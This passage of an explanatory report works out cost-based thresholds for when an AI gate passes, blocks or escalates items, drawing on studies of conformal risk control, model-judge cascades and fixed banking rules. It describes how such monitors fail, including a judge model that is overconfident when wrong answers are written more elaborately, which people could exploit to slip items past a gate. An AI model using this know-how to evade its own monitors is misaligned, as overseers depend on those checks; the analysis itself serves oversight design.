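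Chow's rule assigns the same loss to both kinds of mistake and a fixed loss to declining to decide. A gate needs a version that lets the losses from the two mistakes differ and accounts for reviewer error. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, L the loss from a false pass, B the loss from a false block and r the loss from a review. The reviewer misses a share m of the harmful items and wrongly blocks a share f of the legitimate ones.

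| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | pL |
| Block | (1 − p)B |
| Escalate | r + pmL + (1 − p)fB |

Escalating is better than passing if the third cost is lower than the first, and better than blocking if it is lower than the second. Solving each comparison for p gives two thresholds. The gate should pass an item if p is below

(r + fB) / ((1 − m)L + fB)

and block it if p is above

((1 − f)B − r) / ((1 − f)B + mL)

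Cases between the two thresholds go to the reviewer. If the reviewer is perfect and each type of mistake has a loss of 1, the thresholds become r and 1 − r, which are Chow's cut-offs.

### What the costs imply

Suppose a false pass costs $10,000, a false block $50 and a review $5, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate items and misses 30% of harmful ones. The gate should then pass items with less than about a 0.11% risk of being harmful, block those above about 1.4% and escalate the rest. At a 2% risk, for example, blocking costs $49 on average, compared with $67 for escalating and $200 for passing.

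Now suppose the reviewer misses 86.4% of harmful items, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did. The lower threshold rises to 0.55% and the upper one falls to 0.49%, so no cases are left between them. The gate should pass items below about 0.5%, block the others and never pay for a review. (The testers' prompts carried no sign that a gate had doubts, so a reviewer who receives only suspicious cases might do better.)

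Review is most valuable at a risk of B / (L + B), where passing and blocking cost the same. It is worth paying for at that point, and therefore at any point, only if

(1 − m − f) × LB / (L + B) > r

With these costs, a reviewer has to miss fewer than about 85% of harmful items to be worth $5 a case.

In the next table, the reviewer still misses 30%, but the mistakes have different costs. The last two rows use the average cost of a wrong decision from the earlier undo-window example.

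| Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false block | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50 | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| $1 million | $50 | 0.0011% | 0.014% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 6.7% | 76% |
| $20,300 (one-day undo window) | $50 | 0.053% | 0.69% |
| $5,750 (30-day undo window) | $50 | 0.19% | 2.4% |

When only a false pass is irreversible, as with a leaked customer database, the thresholds for escalating and for blocking both fall. Many cases that used to go to a person should be blocked outright, because relying on a reviewer who misses 30% of million-dollar mistakes is too risky. When a false block is just as bad, as it may be for someone who could lose a home, people should decide nearly every case that isn't clear-cut. If there is more time to undo a mistaken pass, the gate can pass more cases without human review.

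### Scores, queues and tired reviewers

The thresholds assume *calibrated* scores, meaning that about 1% of the items scored at 1% are harmful. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so small errors may not matter. But even that is hard to check when the threshold is 0.11%. By the rule of three, an organisation would need to audit about 2,800 cases from just below the threshold, and find none harmful, to confirm that the risk in those cases was that low.

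Language models also tend to be overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and its confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A platform could similarly set different thresholds for scams and nudity.

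A model can be confident about an item unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where the system declines because similar items have had different answers, from *novelty rejection*, where it declines because its training data contained few similar items. Most ordinary classifiers learn only what separates the classes, so their confidence scores can't show that an item is new. A gate that escalates only when confidence is low could therefore pass a new kind of fraud, unless a separate check looks for unfamiliar items.

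A fixed threshold can also become wrong when the base rate changes. If the share of harmful items rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, the odds that any given item is harmful rise about fivefold. An item that the gate scores at 0.1% then has a real risk of about 0.5%, where review is most valuable, but the gate admits it without review. Setting the threshold by percentile, as Meta does with RADAR, keeps the workload steady, but the gate still admits the same share of items if all of them become riskier.

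Steady workloads matter because reviewers can handle only so many cases. If a gate escalates 3,000 cases a day to a team that can review 1,000, the rest wait, and waiting may do as much harm as a refusal. Reviewing cases in order of arrival is wasteful because some reviews save much more than others. With the original costs, reviewing a case at 0.5% risk saves about $27, compared with $3 for a case at 0.15%. The company can instead raise r in the formulas until the number of escalated cases fits the team. With r at $20, for example, only cases between 0.32% and 0.90% would go to a person. The extra $15 represents what the reviewer could have saved by looking at another case, not money that anyone spends.

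The formulas also treat m as fixed, but reviewers may miss more as their queue grows. Suppose a company's team reviews 100 cases a day with an average risk of 0.4% and misses 30% of the harmful ones. The company then lowers its threshold, which adds 200 cases a day with an average risk of 0.2%. If m stayed at 30%, the extra reviews would prevent $2,800 of losses a day and cost about $1,500, including the false blocks. But if the longer queue raised m to 50% for every case, the team would prevent only $1,200 more in losses a day than before, and the company would be about $300 a day worse off. The company therefore has to measure m at the workload the new threshold would create.

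### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An organisation can choose its threshold by testing candidate thresholds on past cases with known answers, instead of trusting the model's scores. The best-known method of this kind is *conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which works with any model, however badly calibrated.

Suppose a company has n labelled cases and wants to falsely pass at most a share α of all items. For each possible threshold, it counts k, the number of labelled cases that the gate would have passed although they were harmful. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

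(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, k can be at most nine. The added 1 allows for the next case, which might be harmful. It also means that a target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 labelled cases, even if none of them is a false pass.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the new case must come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so that their order carries no information, a condition called *exchangeability*. Second, tightening the threshold must never increase the loss. False passes as a share of all items meet the second condition, but the error rate among passed items may not, since a stricter threshold can remove correct passes and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for m candidate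 thresholds and n labelled cases, with an excess risk of the order of √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.07, which is too large to be much help if the target is 0.1%.

The choice of error rate can also mislead. *CRC-Router* (2026), which decides when software may accept a medical finding without a doctor, limits the chance that a finding is both accepted and wrong. A system that accepted 10% of findings and got a tenth of those wrong would meet a 1% target, but a patient whose finding the software accepted would probably care more about the one-in-ten chance that it was wrong. *CORA* (2026), which controls agents that operate phone apps, instead aims to limit the share of executed actions that are harmful.

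Conformal risk control's guarantee also holds only on average across many possible sets of labelled cases. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a normal curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images. A company calibrates its gate on only one set of cases, so the gate could easily exceed its limit.

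Jung and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold will meet the target with at least 90% probability. They start with the strictest threshold and calculate an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people on the cases it decides. They then loosen the threshold step by step, stopping before that limit exceeds the target. A small model judges first and passes cases it is unsure about to stronger models. If none is confident enough, the system gives no answer.

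They tested this on 1,000 random splits of two datasets, with 500 labelled cases for calibration each time:

| How the threshold was set | Summaries: decided | Summaries: splits with 90% agreement | Chatbot answers: decided | Chatbot answers: splits with 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust GPT-4's own confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Use GPT-4's average on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
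| Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The safety margin matters because, as the second row shows, a threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled cases misses the target on new ones about half the time. The guarantee in the last row is for agreement with most people, who can also be wrong, and meeting it leaves around 40% of cases undecided.

Those undecided cases are hard for people too. In evaluations of chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human annotators shared the majority view on cases the system decided, and 82% on cases it declined to decide. A company that measures its reviewers on typical cases will therefore probably underestimate m and f for escalated cases.

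Jung and colleagues also calibrated their method on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. Larger changes can break such guarantees. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 setups when the data drifted, while one that kept adjusting missed it in one. On an entirely different dataset, both missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. Average risk on the new data was 40–84%, well above the 10% target, so the only way to meet it was to answer almost nothing.

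A threshold that adjusts over time needs a supply of correct answers. *Careful Judge* (2026) gets them from escalated cases, using every human decision to correct the model and recalibrate the threshold. This makes each review more useful, but it doesn't replace random audits, because escalated cases are not typical. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends recalibrating when scores drift, but doesn't specify how people should review the cases that the models decline. The guarantee covers only the cases the gate decides, so a careless reviewer could still make the whole process perform worse than the target.

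### Escalating to a stronger model

A gate can also escalate to a better model, which costs far less than a person. If r falls from $5 to one cent in the original example, the lower threshold drops only from 0.11% to 0.036%. Once review is almost free, the main risk in escalating a legitimate item is that the second model wrongly blocks it.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this arrangement with JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. It charges about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. If JEV's confidence reached a threshold, its verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the case without seeing JEV's answer. The table gives the share of cases escalated and how many percentage points the combination gained or lost compared with using GPT-6 for everything:

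| JEV's verdict stands at | Ordinary comparisons (1,500) | Difficult comparisons (350) | Fact checks (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence | 15% escalated, +1.7 | 45% escalated, −4.3 | 11% escalated, −0.3 |
| 90% | 25%, +1.3 | 65%, −0.9 | 17%, −0.2 |
| 95% | 33%, +1.1 | 77%, −0.9 | 22%, −0.1 |
| 99% | 53%, +0.5 | 90%, 0.0 | 31%, 0.0 |

No single threshold suits all three tasks. At a threshold of 80%, the combination beats GPT-6 on ordinary comparisons, where the two models make different mistakes, but scores more than four points below it on difficult ones. To match GPT-6 on the difficult comparisons, it has to escalate nine cases in ten, which saves little.

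Li and colleagues calculated these results after the fact, so they also ran a live test with rules fixed in advance. For each of two new sets of difficult questions, they labelled 100 pairs of answers and chose the loosest threshold that kept the estimated loss, plus a margin for chance, within two points. The thresholds were 95% and 99%. On the remaining 570 pairs, the combination escalated 74% and was right 90.2% of the time, the same as GPT-6, for about three quarters of the price. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time.

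In simulations on the earlier data, the margin for chance made large losses much less common. Without it, the chosen threshold lost more than two points in 40–50% of attempts, however many labels the researchers used. With the margin and about 100 labels, losses that large occurred in about 5% of attempts, and in 0.6% when each task had its own threshold.

JEV's confidence was unreliable on some material. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong in 7.9% of cases where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% where the right answer was. People could learn to exploit this to get something past a gate. When JEV checked general text for made-up claims without a source to compare against, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

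Escalation can't repair errors that both models make. GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors on the difficult comparisons, so m in the threshold formula would be about 20%. In the main test, JEV was completely confident on 2,332 cases, and the two models were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them. Both disagreed with the official answer on about 50, though some of those official answers were wrong.

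A stronger model is therefore worth its price only if it adds information. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, call a judge a *copy* if its verdicts add no information once the other judges' verdicts are known. On one set of comparisons, a panel of all seven available judges was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge, at 68.2%. Choosing judges by what each added for a given kind of case raised accuracy to 73.3%, with an average of 3.5 judges per case.

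Li and colleagues count every mistake equally, which makes sense for comparing chatbot answers. In the original example, a false pass costs 200 times as much as a false block, so a company could match GPT-6's accuracy and still lose money by making more false passes. Li and colleagues also did not test JEV on agents' actions.

### Rules that always escalate

Some thresholds are too low to enforce with a score. If a false pass costs $1 million, the gate in the example should pass only items with a risk below 0.0011%, and confirming a risk that low would require auditing about 280,000 cases without finding an error. A company can instead write a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to review every payment to a sanctioned country. Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session is also a fixed rule, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's estimate of the next command's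 risk.

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared fixed rules with a model's own discretion. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander, invented 300 banking cases and had a language model approve, decline, escalate or defer each one under a written policy. In a second version, software applied rules that the model could not override, including these:

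| If the case has | The software |
|---|---|
| A flag for insider dealing | Escalates it |
| An amount over $1 million and a risk score above 0.7 | Escalates it |
| A sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9 | Declines it |
| Less than 15% of the required information | Defers it |

The rules decided about a third of the cases. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, but this greatly overstates the rules' benefit. The researchers had also used fixed rules, based on the same risk scores and flags, to define the correct answers, so the test partly measured how well two sets of rules agreed. Nor can the rules account for the whole improvement, because deciding a third of the cases could add at most 33 points and accuracy rose by 49. The second version also made the model produce three candidate decisions before choosing one and retry if its reasons were too short or repetitive, so those changes must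 have helped.

The researchers then made the cases harder:

| Cases | Accuracy with written policy only | Accuracy with fixed rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 91% |
| Slightly higher risk scores | 42% | 87% |
| Risk scores moved close to the rules' cut-offs | 34% | 64% |
| Information removed | 33% | 39% |

A fixed cut-off treats risk scores of 0.69 and 0.71 differently even if the gap between them is only noise, which may be why accuracy dropped so much in the third row. The last row is a partly unfair test of the rules because the researchers set the correct answers before removing any information. Software that deferred an incomplete case could therefore lose points for a sensible decision.

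Fixed rules have other drawbacks. They escalate harmless cases along with harmful ones, which takes up reviewers' time, and someone who knows about a $1 million limit can split a payment in two to stay under it. They also work only for dangers that somebody anticipated and that can be detected from reliable data. A bank usually knows the amount of a transfer, but a rule against "deleting important files" would still need a model to judge which files are important.

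The study also looked at what the reviewer receives. With the written policy alone, 27% of deferrals were empty, such as one that asked for further review "due to the complexity of the situation". Adding the rules reduced this to 7%, but the model deferred so few cases under the written policy that the difference could be chance. The 7% is also low partly because the researchers automatically gave every deferral written by the rules a perfect score. Among the deferrals the model wrote itself with the rules added, about 41% were empty. A deferral written by a rule still names the missing information and the limit the case failed to meet, so the reviewer knows what to ask for. It can do this without recommending a decision, which may matter because Benk and Miller's participants accepted weaker evidence once they had seen a recommendation.
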